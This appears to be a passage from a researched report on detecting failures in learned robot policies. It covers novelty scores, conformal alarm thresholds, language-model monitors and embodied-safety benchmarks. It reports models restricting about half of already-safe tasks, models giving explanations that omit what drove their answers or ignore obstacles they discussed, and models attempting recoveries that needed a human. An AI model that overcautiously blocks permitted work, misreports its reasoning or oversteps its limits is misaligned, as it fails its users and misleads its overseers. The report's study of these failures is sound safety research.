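Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its normal variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, an input 10 units from the average along the first has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, while an input 10 units from the average along the second has a distance of 10. The formula also gives a large distance to an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary on their own.

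Distance from the average of the training data can mislead when the data form more than one cluster. If a robot has trained in kitchens and bedrooms, its features may form two clusters, and an input halfway between them could be close to the average but unlike anything in the data. Measuring the distance to the few nearest training examples avoids this problem but requires storing them.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe the data more flexibly by training a network to convert observations from good demonstrations into something that resembles random noise of a standard size. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce abnormally large outputs, so the researchers use the squared size of the output as a warning score, which they call logpZO.

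All these distances depend on what the features contain. If a driving network has learned that a vehicle's markings don't affect its movement, a patrol car and a private car may have nearly identical features, and no formula applied to those features could then tell the two cars apart.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. All of them fit that data, but they can disagree on inputs unlike it. Five networks might agree on the position of a familiar mug's handle to within a centimetre, but place the handle of a strange jug in five different spots. The amount of disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

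Ten networks need about ten times as much computing as one, which is a serious problem for a robot that has to choose new movements several times a second. The networks can also all make the same mistake. For example, all ten may learn to identify pans by the kitchens around them, and then give the pan on the sofa the same wrong label.

Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because they require more computation and because earlier research had found that a less demanding method, random network distillation, worked better. This method uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on data from successful runs. The second network does this poorly on inputs unlike its training data, and the size of its error is the warning score.

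### Inconsistent plans

If a policy plans several actions at a time, disagreement between successive plans is another clue that the situation is unfamiliar. When a policy plans 50 actions, carries out 25 and plans again, as π0.7 can, the old and new plans both cover the next 25 steps. A policy that is working well may pass an obstacle on either side, but its plans shouldn't keep switching sides.

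Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel around this idea. Two single plans can differ by chance, because these policies choose at random among good options. Sentinel therefore samples a whole batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance *D* between the old batch and the new one over the steps they share. It adds up the distances during the run,

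η = Σ_i D(plans at i, plans at i + 1),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Adding them up lets it catch a slight but constant jitter as well as a sudden change of plan.

A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by steadily putting an object in the wrong place. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends video of the run to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but perhaps fast enough when the robot has stalled.

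The two checks together detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either did alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that the tests included closing a box and covering an object in simulation, and tucking in a chair with a real robot. These were impressive results for 2024, but each policy performed only one task.

The consistency check was slow in later tests. When Xu and colleagues ran it without the video check, sampling 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, successful runs lasted an average of 151 steps, but the alarm came at step 352 on average. With a threshold that changed during the run, the average fell to step 119.

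### Classifiers trained on a policy's internal features

The detector in *SAFE* learns from failures as well as successes. Researchers run a VLA many times and label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when a failed run went wrong. They train a small network to predict the label from the features in the VLA's final layer. One version gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values as the run continues. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

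Failures on different tasks may produce similar internal features in the policy. In one set of simulated tasks, the features of failing runs clustered in one region regardless of the task.

The main real-world test used a Franka arm with π0-FAST, an older relative of π0.7. The researchers recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, which included closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. They trained the detectors on ten tasks and held back three, and did this five times with a different split each time. The table gives the AUC for the main methods.

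| Warning signal | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty (best version) | 59.2% | 53.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.5% | 53.9% |
| Distance to nearest examples | 80.4% | 60.3% |
| Random network distillation | 62.0% | 45.8% |
| logpZO | 64.4% | 52.2% |
| Inconsistent plans (one plan per step) | 45.2% | 38.0% |
| SAFE classifier | 86.8% | 64.2% |

The SAFE classifier did best in both columns, but on new tasks it ranked a failed run above a successful one only 64 times in 100. Most of the others were close to guessing on new tasks. The one-plan version of the consistency check did worse than guessing, perhaps because a frozen robot keeps making the same plan. The full version, with ten plans per step, was too slow for the real arm and averaged 65% on new tasks in simulation.

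SAFE's average in simulation was much better, at 81% on training tasks and 78% on new ones. The paper suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. If so, the lower real-world result is probably the better guide to how well SAFE would work on a household robot.

In one simulated test, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved, so the detector was presumably responding to the starting scene and may have learned which tasks and layouts were difficult. Such a warning is still useful, but it is different from detecting a mistake. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper.

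### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Each of these methods produces a score, and engineers have to choose the score that triggers an alarm, as the DCASE teams did. Conformal prediction is a principled way to choose this threshold using only successful runs.

The engineers record *n* successful runs, note the highest warning score in each, and sort these *n* numbers from smallest to largest. To keep false alarms below a chosen rate α, they set the threshold at the

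⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest.

Now the robot makes another successful run. If the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new run has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 100. It triggers a false alarm only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. This holds for any distribution of the scores, even if the score is useless for detecting failures.

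Using the highest score in each run makes the limit cover the whole run. If a robot had a separate 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 300 steps, it would almost never finish a run without one. Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* refine this method with a threshold that changes over time. They average the scores of successful runs at each moment, then add a margin wide enough that most other successful runs stay below the threshold throughout.

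Low false-alarm rates require many runs. With 18 runs and α = 5%, the formula selects the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which doesn't exist, so at least 19 runs are needed. Xu and colleagues based the margin on only 12 to 18 runs in five of their eight real-robot set-ups. With n runs, the lowest false-alarm limit they could support is 1/(n + 1), which is between 5.3% and 7.7% for these set-ups, above their 5% target.

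The guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it while missing every failure. The limit also applies only to the average across all kinds of runs. If a tenth of a robot's runs are at night, its false-alarm rate could be 1% by day and 41% at night and still average 5%.

### When new runs differ from the old ones

An unfamiliar situation breaks exchangeability. If a robot has made 99 runs in one kitchen and makes the next in another, the scores may well reveal which run came last. Suppose the highest scores from runs in the old kitchen follow a bell curve, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. If the new kitchen raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%, and if it raises them by two, to 64%. A change that lowers the scores would cause missed failures instead.

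Xu and colleagues, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, measured this effect with their FAIL-Detect system, which combines scores such as logpZO with conformal thresholds. Their two-armed robot folded a red towel or cleaned up a spill. To make the folding task unfamiliar, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. For the spill, they supplied a green cleaning towel, although the training data contained only white and grey ones. In simulation, they moved the camera 10 centimetres partway through a run.

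The best average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so 74% could mean catching 74% of failures while wrongly flagging 26% of successful runs. The fastest methods usually warned of a failure before a successful run would have ended.

Thresholds set using runs in familiar conditions still worked in simulation after the camera moved. On the real robot in unfamiliar conditions, most methods did worse with such thresholds, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successful runs were slow and jerky, so flagging them was arguably right. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a robot has no such runs when it first encounters those conditions.

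*SAFE* had similar trouble with its thresholds. On three of its five sets of tests, false alarms on new tasks exceeded the chosen limit.

In the most recent attempt to deal with this, *SAFECAST* (August 2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues retrained and recalibrated the SAFE detector with runs that they had deliberately disturbed. They added distracting objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions, then let the policy try again. Their real-robot tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and unusual starting positions.

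The table gives the F1 score for identifying failed runs, averaged over a wide range of thresholds, and the score for a monitor that always predicts failure.

| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

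SAFECAST improved on SAFE every time. But with π0 on the real arm, it scored well below a monitor that always predicts failure, and even its most sensitive setting reached an F1 score of only 0.67. The comparison is a little harsh, because always predicting failure gets a high F1 score when most runs fail, as about 58% did here. Such a monitor would be useless in practice, since it would interrupt every successful run. Still, a low F1 score means the detector missed many failures, raised many false alarms, or both. F1 doesn't measure how early an alarm comes.

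When Rajaprakash and colleagues made the disturbed runs in simulation more varied by adding new lighting, table colours and sentence structures, the detector usually did worse than with only the original distracting objects and rewordings. They acknowledge that the detector may still perform worse under disturbances they did not include, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

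### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), by Zhen Fang and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason to expect difficulties like these. For detectors trained only on familiar examples, they called detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve, whatever the novel cases turn out to be. They proved that, without assumptions about the novel cases, this is impossible for practically any useful type of detector.

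As an invented example, suppose a robot's sensor gives one number, and readings from familiar scenes are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The robot is tested in two towns, and half of the scenes in each test are novel. Novel scenes give readings between 8 and 10 in the first town and between 12 and 14 in the second. The detector raises an alarm when a reading is above some threshold.

The best threshold for the first town is 8, which catches every novel scene but also raises false alarms on a fifth of the familiar ones. For the second town, a threshold of 11 catches every novel scene with no false alarms. But the detector must use the same threshold in both towns, because the training data contain only familiar scenes and are identical for both. A threshold of 11 would miss every novel scene in the first town, and a threshold of 8 would cause needless false alarms in the second. Another million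 familiar scenes would not help, because they contain no information about which town the robot will visit.

Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about novelty. The Mahalanobis distance works if novel inputs have features far from the training average. Ensembles work if their networks disagree about novel inputs. SAFE works if new failures produce internal features in the policy similar to those of earlier failures, which may be why it did much better in simulation than on the real arm.

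These assumptions are often reasonable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) notes that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability, roughly by letting the amount of training data needed vary from one problem to another instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all. Several of the negative results then become positive.

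This is encouraging for the theory, but less so for an engineer who must decide whether a robot is ready. If the amount of data needed depends on cases nobody has met, the engineer will struggle to know when there is enough.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if novel situations are rare. Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 is novel, and a monitor catches 95% of novel situations and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. In a million situations:

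| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel situations | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary situations | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are true. This is also why a conformal limit of 1% does not make an alarm 99% likely to be right. The limit applies to the chance of an alarm when all is well, not to the chance that a given alarm is false.

The problem tends not to show up in laboratory tests because they contain so many failures. In the real-robot test of SAFE, half of the recorded runs were failures. If the same hypothetical monitor caught 95% of those failures and raised false alarms on 1% of the successful runs, about 99% of its alarms would be correct.

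The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms on the road to be true. Conformal calibration at that rate needs about 10,500 successful runs. A large fleet of cars could collect that many fairly easily, but a small robotics laboratory could not.

Requiring two monitors to agree would also help if their errors were independent. The pair would then catch about 90 of the 100 novel situations and raise only about 100 false alarms. But two monitors that use the same cameras probably make many of the same mistakes, as the camera and lidar did at the plastic sheet.

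How much false alarms matter depends on how the robot responds to them. Slowing down briefly ten thousand times may be acceptable, but stopping on a freeway ten thousand times would not be.

### Unfamiliar or dangerous?

Many novel situations are harmless. A car painted for a carnival may be unlike anything in the training data, but a driver only has to treat it as a car. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar case, a distant bird of an unknown breed. A perfect novelty detector would correctly flag both, but the alarms would be useless.

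Dangerous situations can also look ordinary. A stopped school bus is a common sight, so a novelty detector run on the camera images would probably have flagged nothing when Waymo's cars drove past one. Sinha and colleagues note that most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty apply only when the inputs change, so they would also miss a concept shift, such as the one caused by a drone's worn motors.

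Predicting failure is therefore often a better goal than detecting novelty. *SAFE* makes this argument for general-purpose robots, which constantly receive new tasks and succeed at some of them. In its tests on the real arm, the classifier trained to predict failure outperformed every measure of distance or novelty.

To train a failure predictor, someone has to collect examples of failure. Thirty failed attempts to close a drawer are easy to collect, but staging thirty failed encounters with a school bus would be too dangerous. Simulation can supply some of the failures. In one test by Rajaprakash and colleagues, a detector trained on simulated runs and calibrated on real ones did better than a detector that used only their small set of real runs. Novelty detection remains useful where failures are too dangerous to collect or too varied to list.

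The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. In the robot experiments, a run succeeds if the robot completes its task. By that standard, a robot that closes a laptop on a pair of scissors has succeeded, and so has a car that drives past a police road block and reaches its destination on time. A detector trained on such labels would classify these runs as successes, so whoever labels the data has to recognise them as failures.

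## Can general-purpose AI models supply the missing common sense?

A general-purpose AI model might recognise that driving past a road block is a mistake even if nobody has labelled it as one. Large language models and vision-language models train on much of what people have written and photographed, including news reports, driving manuals and accident records. The hypothesis is that such a model may recognise what an odd scene means even if no robot data contain anything like it.

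A driving dataset may contain very few traffic breaks like the one on I-280, but many web pages explain them. A model trained on those pages could probably explain why a patrol car is zigzagging across a freeway. Getting from camera images to the right explanation in time, and then getting the robot to act on it, is harder.

### Familiar objects in odd combinations

Some Tesla cars have misread switched-off traffic lights carried on a truck, and others have braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In a sense the cars' object detectors were right, since these were traffic lights and stop signs. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such a scene a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of familiar things. Methods that measure a network's uncertainty or an image's distance from the training data can easily miss these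 anomalies.

Their monitor worked in two stages. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of short phrases, such as an object's name followed by "near the road". A language model from OpenAI then went through the list and judged whether anything on it might cause a driving mistake. The researchers gave the model instructions and examples but did not train it on driving data.

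The monitor was tested in a driving simulator on 50 anomalies, including trucks carrying traffic lights, stop signs on billboards, and an elephant in the next lane. The comparison methods were the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, which estimates a network's epistemic uncertainty.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with a correct list of objects | 100% | 8% |
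| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The scoring makes all the monitors look better than they are. A single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch, but the false-alarm rate is per check. In the drives that contained anomalies, the language model raised false alarms on 12% of checks. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 72% of the anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But the scoring clearly doesn't account for all of the language model's success, because the Mahalanobis distance had the same advantage and about as many false alarms overall, yet caught only half as many anomalies.

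Most of the errors came from the object detector, as the second row of the table shows. It sometimes reported things that weren't there, especially billboards, and it labelled one real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard. A language model that reasons correctly from that label will conclude that the car can ignore the sign, which is worse than having no monitor. Newer models take in images directly instead of a list of detected objects, but they can still misread the images, as the tests of police gestures showed.

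The language model also caught only 9% of the mistakes made by the car's object detector, compared with 80% for SCOD, at similar false-alarm rates. So it complements the detectors in the previous section but can't replace them.

Elhafsi and colleagues then tried the approach on a learned policy that put coloured blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of objects chosen to confuse the robot, such as a spatula with a square purple head among purple blocks, and only 16% of harmless ones, which is close to how a person would sort them. But the model was much less useful for predicting failures, because the policy failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object on the table, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for an empty spot. Common sense helps predict mistakes that a person might make, but learned policies also make other kinds.

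### Reasoning slowly while keeping a way out

A language model that reasons at length may take seconds to answer, and a moving robot may not have them. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system called AESOP to deal with this. It pairs a fast detector with a slow reasoner, and it works as follows on a delivery drone:

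1. Before the flight, engineers collect observations from ordinary operation. A small language model turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the observation means, and the drone stores them all.
2. In flight, the drone embeds each new observation and compares it with the stored ones. This can run 20 times a second on a small onboard computer.
3. If nothing stored is similar enough, the drone sends a description of the scene to a larger language model, along with a list of possible fallbacks, such as landing in a field or in a car park.
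4. While it waits, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback on the list.
5. The larger model either dismisses the anomaly, and the drone carries on, or picks a fallback, and the drone goes there.

The simplest version of the score in step 2 is

s = −max_i [ (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖) ],

where *e* is the new embedding and the e_i are the stored ones. The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score is low if at least one past observation was similar.

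Step 4 is the unusual part. The planner computes a separate path to each fallback and requires all of them to begin with the same movements. If u_i(t) is the command at time *t* on the way to fallback *i*, *K* is the longest time the reasoner may take, and *T* is the planning horizon, then

u_i(t), …, u_i(t + K) = u_j(t), …, u_j(t + K) for all *i* and *j*,

and each path must reach its own fallback just after t + T. Until the answer arrives, the drone makes only movements that suit every option.

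In an invented example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when its detector flags something strange 50 metres ahead. The car can brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 37.5 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for the 1.5 seconds that the reasoner takes, it will have only 27.5 metres left and can no longer stop in time. If it brakes gently during that time, at 2 metres per second squared, it will have nearly 30 metres left and need 24, so it can still either stop or drive on. The planner in AESOP slows down like this without a separate instruction, because slowing down usually keeps the options available.

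In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the fallback chosen by the language model. A planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the language model's delay did so in 23% of flights, and one that began planning only after the danger was confirmed did so in 15%.

The mathematical guarantee is that the drone can reach whichever fallback the model picks, even if that means landing in the wrong place, so the 100% doesn't mean that the choice was right. Sinha and colleagues tested the model's judgement separately on written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The low rate for harmless anomalies partly addresses the problem of harmless novelty, since most cars painted for a carnival would get through. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 caught only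 65% of the dangers.

That reasoning was also slow. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but when the researchers timed the models from the drone's onboard computer, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason through a scene, and the weaker GPT-3.5 took 3.1. Engineers could set *K* to 20 seconds, but the robot would then have to keep every option available for that long. A drone can do this by hovering, but a car on a freeway would more or less have to stop, which may be the most dangerous thing to do there.

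### A reasoning model that supervises a movement model

General-purpose models are now faster, and developers use them for more than raising alarms. In Google DeepMind's current system, a vision-language model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") directs a separate VLA. Developers register the VLA as a tool, a function that ER 2 can call (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). ER 2 watches the video feed, gives the VLA one step at a time in words, checks whether the step has worked, then repeats it, corrects it or moves on. It can plan the next step while the robot is still moving.

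ER 2 identified the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was less good at judging how far a task had got. Asked to place video frames in one of five levels of progress, it was right 57.4% of the time, and random guessing would give about 20% if the levels were equally common. Utomo reproduces DeepMind's scores for supervision itself, with different things carrying out the model's instructions:

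| What carried out the instructions | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that a person controlled remotely | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A real robot with a VLA | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A simulated robot with a VLA | 37.4% | 42.9% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that clumsy movement causes a good part of the failures. But ER 2 still fell 26 points short of a perfect score when a person did the moving, even though a person can fill in what a vague instruction leaves out. A better VLA alone probably wouldn't eliminate that shortfall.

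DeepMind also measured how well ER 2 follows safety instructions and detects people within a metre of the robot. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 97.9% on the first test and 93.0% on the second, up from 47.2% and 51.1% for a model released a few months earlier. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

Delay is still a concern. DeepMind advertises fluid control without pauses to think, but Utomo notes that the streaming version accepts only one image per second. A person walking at normal speed covers about 1.4 metres in that time, so they could go from a safe distance to touching the arm between two images.

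Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up, so no single layer has to be perfect. It also cautions that the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5's ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company recommends its new model for planning and checking a robot's tasks. But *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's permitted uses, tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, including transport and healthcare, where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure somebody.

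### Cars that reason in words before choosing a path

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, presented in 2025, uses one model both to reason about a situation and to plan the car's path. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why (for instance, that it should slow down because a cyclist is moving out around a parked van), and then produces a path for the next few seconds. Nvidia reported that on difficult cases its paths were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that did not reason in words. It also reported a delay of 99 milliseconds in a test car, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. Newer versions have followed, so these figures may understate what the current one can do.

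The explanations should make such a car easier to inspect. If the car drove around a patrol car, engineers could check whether its explanation was "slow vehicle" or "police holding traffic". That would help them diagnose the error, which was hard to do in Waymo's closed-lane incidents. But the explanations are useful for this only if they affect the path. A model could learn to produce plausible explanations and plausible paths from the same images, with little connection between the two.

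There is good evidence that language models can give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to pick (A) on new questions, but in their step-by-step explanations they never mentioned the pattern and justified the answer on other grounds. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a related fault in AI agents that were told to avoid obstacles while controlling a robot. The agents discussed the obstacles in their written reasoning but ignored them in their plans, and the robot displaced obstacles in most episodes.

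Nvidia responded by training the model further after it had learned from examples, rewarding it when its path matched its explanation. By Nvidia's measure, this improved consistency by 37%. That should help, but the explanation may still not control the path, because a model could settle on a path first and then describe it accurately. Engineers could test this by editing the explanation partway through, for example by replacing "slow vehicle" with "police holding traffic", and checking whether the path changes. If the car still pulled out to overtake, they could not rely on its explanation to understand why.

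### Scores on physical common sense

Several benchmarks try to measure this common sense directly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV 2.0, which has three parts. The first contains 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from US hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case, and the model must identify the likely injury, its severity, and the effect of telling the grandmother. The second part has 287 generated videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and the model must also pick the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. In the third, the model gets a picture and a physical limit on the robot, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg, and points to the objects the robot may handle.

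The leading models of September 2025 recognised danger best when it was described in text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. The top score for predicting how an action would affect the risk was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude was 27 points less accurate. In the third part of the test, models pointed to forbidden objects in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and they had the most trouble with the shape and type of the gripper.

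The hypothesis should lead us to expect this pattern. People have written a great deal about children and pills but very little about which mugs a two-fingered clamp can hold without tipping them. Jindal and colleagues found that all the models did better with more reasoning, and that models trained on worked examples of such constraints beat all the others. But more reasoning takes more time, and the small, fast models that could run on a robot generally scored lower.

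DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 to test how well the reasoning model does the supervisor's job. According to Parada, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when uncertain. Utomo points out that the launch announcement gives no scores and leaves them to a separate technical report.

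*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers similar topics and reports scores for current models. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. The model must choose to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, or proceed under stated constraints. In the sequences, where something may already have gone wrong, it can also try to recover or hand control to a human. A complete decision requires the right choice, the right reason and a workable next action. For example, when a knife is being passed to someone, the model must notice that the blade points at the recipient and propose an action that fixes this.

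| Model | Right choice, single images | Complete decision, single images | Complete decision, sequences | Safe tasks needlessly restricted, single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 56.1% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 55.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.6% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 48.5% | 60.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.4% | 24.1% | 26.9% | 82.6% |

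Three experts labelled a sample without seeing the official answers, and their majority vote matched those answers on 94.0% of the single images, compared with 72.6% for the best models. The experts' figure covers only the choice, not the reason or the next action.

The best models mostly err toward caution. Claude Opus 5.5 never went along with a harmful request when shown single images, and it proceeded in only 4.6% of the cases that called for a safeguard, a question or a refusal. But it also restricted almost half of the tasks that were already safe. A household robot that behaved this way would do little damage, though its owner might well switch off the robot or the safety model.

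Recognising a risk was often easier than dealing with it. In sequences that called for constraints, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had made the right choice and named the right risk. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 20.2%. Models also differed in when they handed control to a human. Claude did so in 22.2% of recoverable situations, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover on its own in 84.9% of situations that needed a human.

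Cui and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on safety examples. Its rate of complete decisions on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. It stopped attempting recoveries where a human was needed, but it also handed 55.6% of recoverable situations to a human, up from 7.1%. The training seems to have increased the model's overall caution more than its ability to tell which situations needed a human.

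### Does a good answer lead to a good action?

A model asked about danger in a photograph can infer from the question that there may be some. A working robot gets an instruction to do a job and has to notice any danger while doing it.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests this in simulated homes. Models receive an instruction and images from the robot's cameras, then either choose actions, such as picking up an object at a chosen point in the image, or refuse. On the hazardous tasks, Gemini 4 Argon refused safely 72.2% of the time and caused harm 23.8% of the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a faster and cheaper model that is more likely to drive a real robot, the figures were 59.3% and 31.1%. On EmbodiSafety, which uses single images, the same model accepted no harmful requests and missed a needed intervention in only 5.2% of cases. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but that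 difference alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

The SafeGesture study found a similar gap between recognising hand gestures and responding to them. Narrower robot policies have the problem too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a study in which tabletop policies that completed more than 90% of their tasks did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes, such as hitting one object while moving another. It also reports that researchers had to halt tests in which a leading general-purpose model directly steered a real robot's hand, after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

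Some developers have responded by putting the restraint outside the model. *LEASH* (2026) proposes a safety layer that works with any general-purpose model and almost any robot it controls. This makes sense if models recognise dangers but don't act on them, because the layer can block a movement regardless of the model's reasoning. It helps less when nobody foresaw the danger, since somebody has to specify what the layer should block. The paper also lists slow execution, high running costs and limited dexterity among these robots' remaining weaknesses.

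### Have the models met these scenes before?

The scenes in these tests may also be less novel to the models than they would be to a robot. The truck carrying traffic lights had been in the news before Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt it in their simulator, so their language model may have trained on an account of that incident. A high score on well-known oddities is therefore weak evidence about how a model would judge one that nobody has described, even though the approach is meant to draw on the written record for what robot data leave out.

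A video generator made EmbodiSafety's images for the benchmark, so the images are new, but the situations may still be familiar. GPT-5.6 Sol made complete decisions in 50.3% of the single-image tasks, and still did so in 32.3% when Cui and colleagues removed the images and left only the instructions. A good part of its score therefore came from what such instructions usually imply. On the image sequences, its score fell by 13 points when the earlier images were out of order, so it was also using the events in them.

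The developers have safeguards against tests that are too easy. ASIMOV 2.0 starts from real injuries, which are often stranger than what a researcher would invent, and human experts checked the answers in EmbodiSafety. But GPT-5.6 wrote the EmbodiSafety scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped turn the hospital reports into test scenes. A language model that writes a safety test will tend to leave out situations that language models don't anticipate, and a robot that relies on a language model for common sense most needs testing in those situations.

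## When should a robot act, stop or ask?

A runtime monitor or a general-purpose model can at best estimate how likely a robot is to be wrong. The robot still needs a rule for turning that estimate into a decision. The computer scientist C. K. Chow derived one in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition machines that can decline to answer. Much of the later research on asking for help extends Chow's rule.

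### Chow's rule

Suppose a robot in a care home sorts residents' pills and can ask a nurse about any of them. Write *p* for the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, *C* for the cost of a mistake and *c* for the cost of interrupting the nurse. Guessing costs *pC* on average. If the nurse is always right, asking costs *c*, so the robot should act on its guess when

pC < c, or equivalently p < c / C.

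If a mistake carries a penalty of 1,000 and a question a penalty of 5, the robot should act without asking only when its chance of error is below 0.5%. At 0.3%, the expected penalty for acting is 3, so the robot should act. At 2%, it is 20, so the robot should ask. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties.

Asking can also be worse than guessing. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that a machine choosing between two answers should never decline if the penalty for declining is more than half the penalty for an error, since a random guess is right half the time. By this logic, if giving the wrong pill has a penalty of 1,000 and calling the nurse has a penalty above 500, the robot should pick between two pills at random. This sounds absurd because the basic rule leaves out an option that a real robot has, which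 is to leave both pills in the cupboard.

Nurses make mistakes too. If the nurse is wrong 1% of the time, at the same cost per mistake, asking costs 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15 on average, and the threshold rises to 1.5%. With *q* for the helper's chance of error, the robot should act when

p < q + c / C.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a machine passes a case to a helper if its own expected loss exceeds the helper's by at least the penalty for asking.

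Allowing for the helper's errors matters most when mistakes are very serious. With a perfect nurse, raising the penalty for a mistake from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the threshold from 0.5% to 0.005%, and the robot asks about nearly everything. With a nurse who is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold falls only from 1.5% to 1.005%. A robot that is wrong 0.8% of the time gains nothing by letting this nurse decide, however serious a mix-up would be. But it might gain a lot by using the nurse's answer as a second opinion. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 1 case in 12,500, and any disagreement would be a reason to check the pill again.

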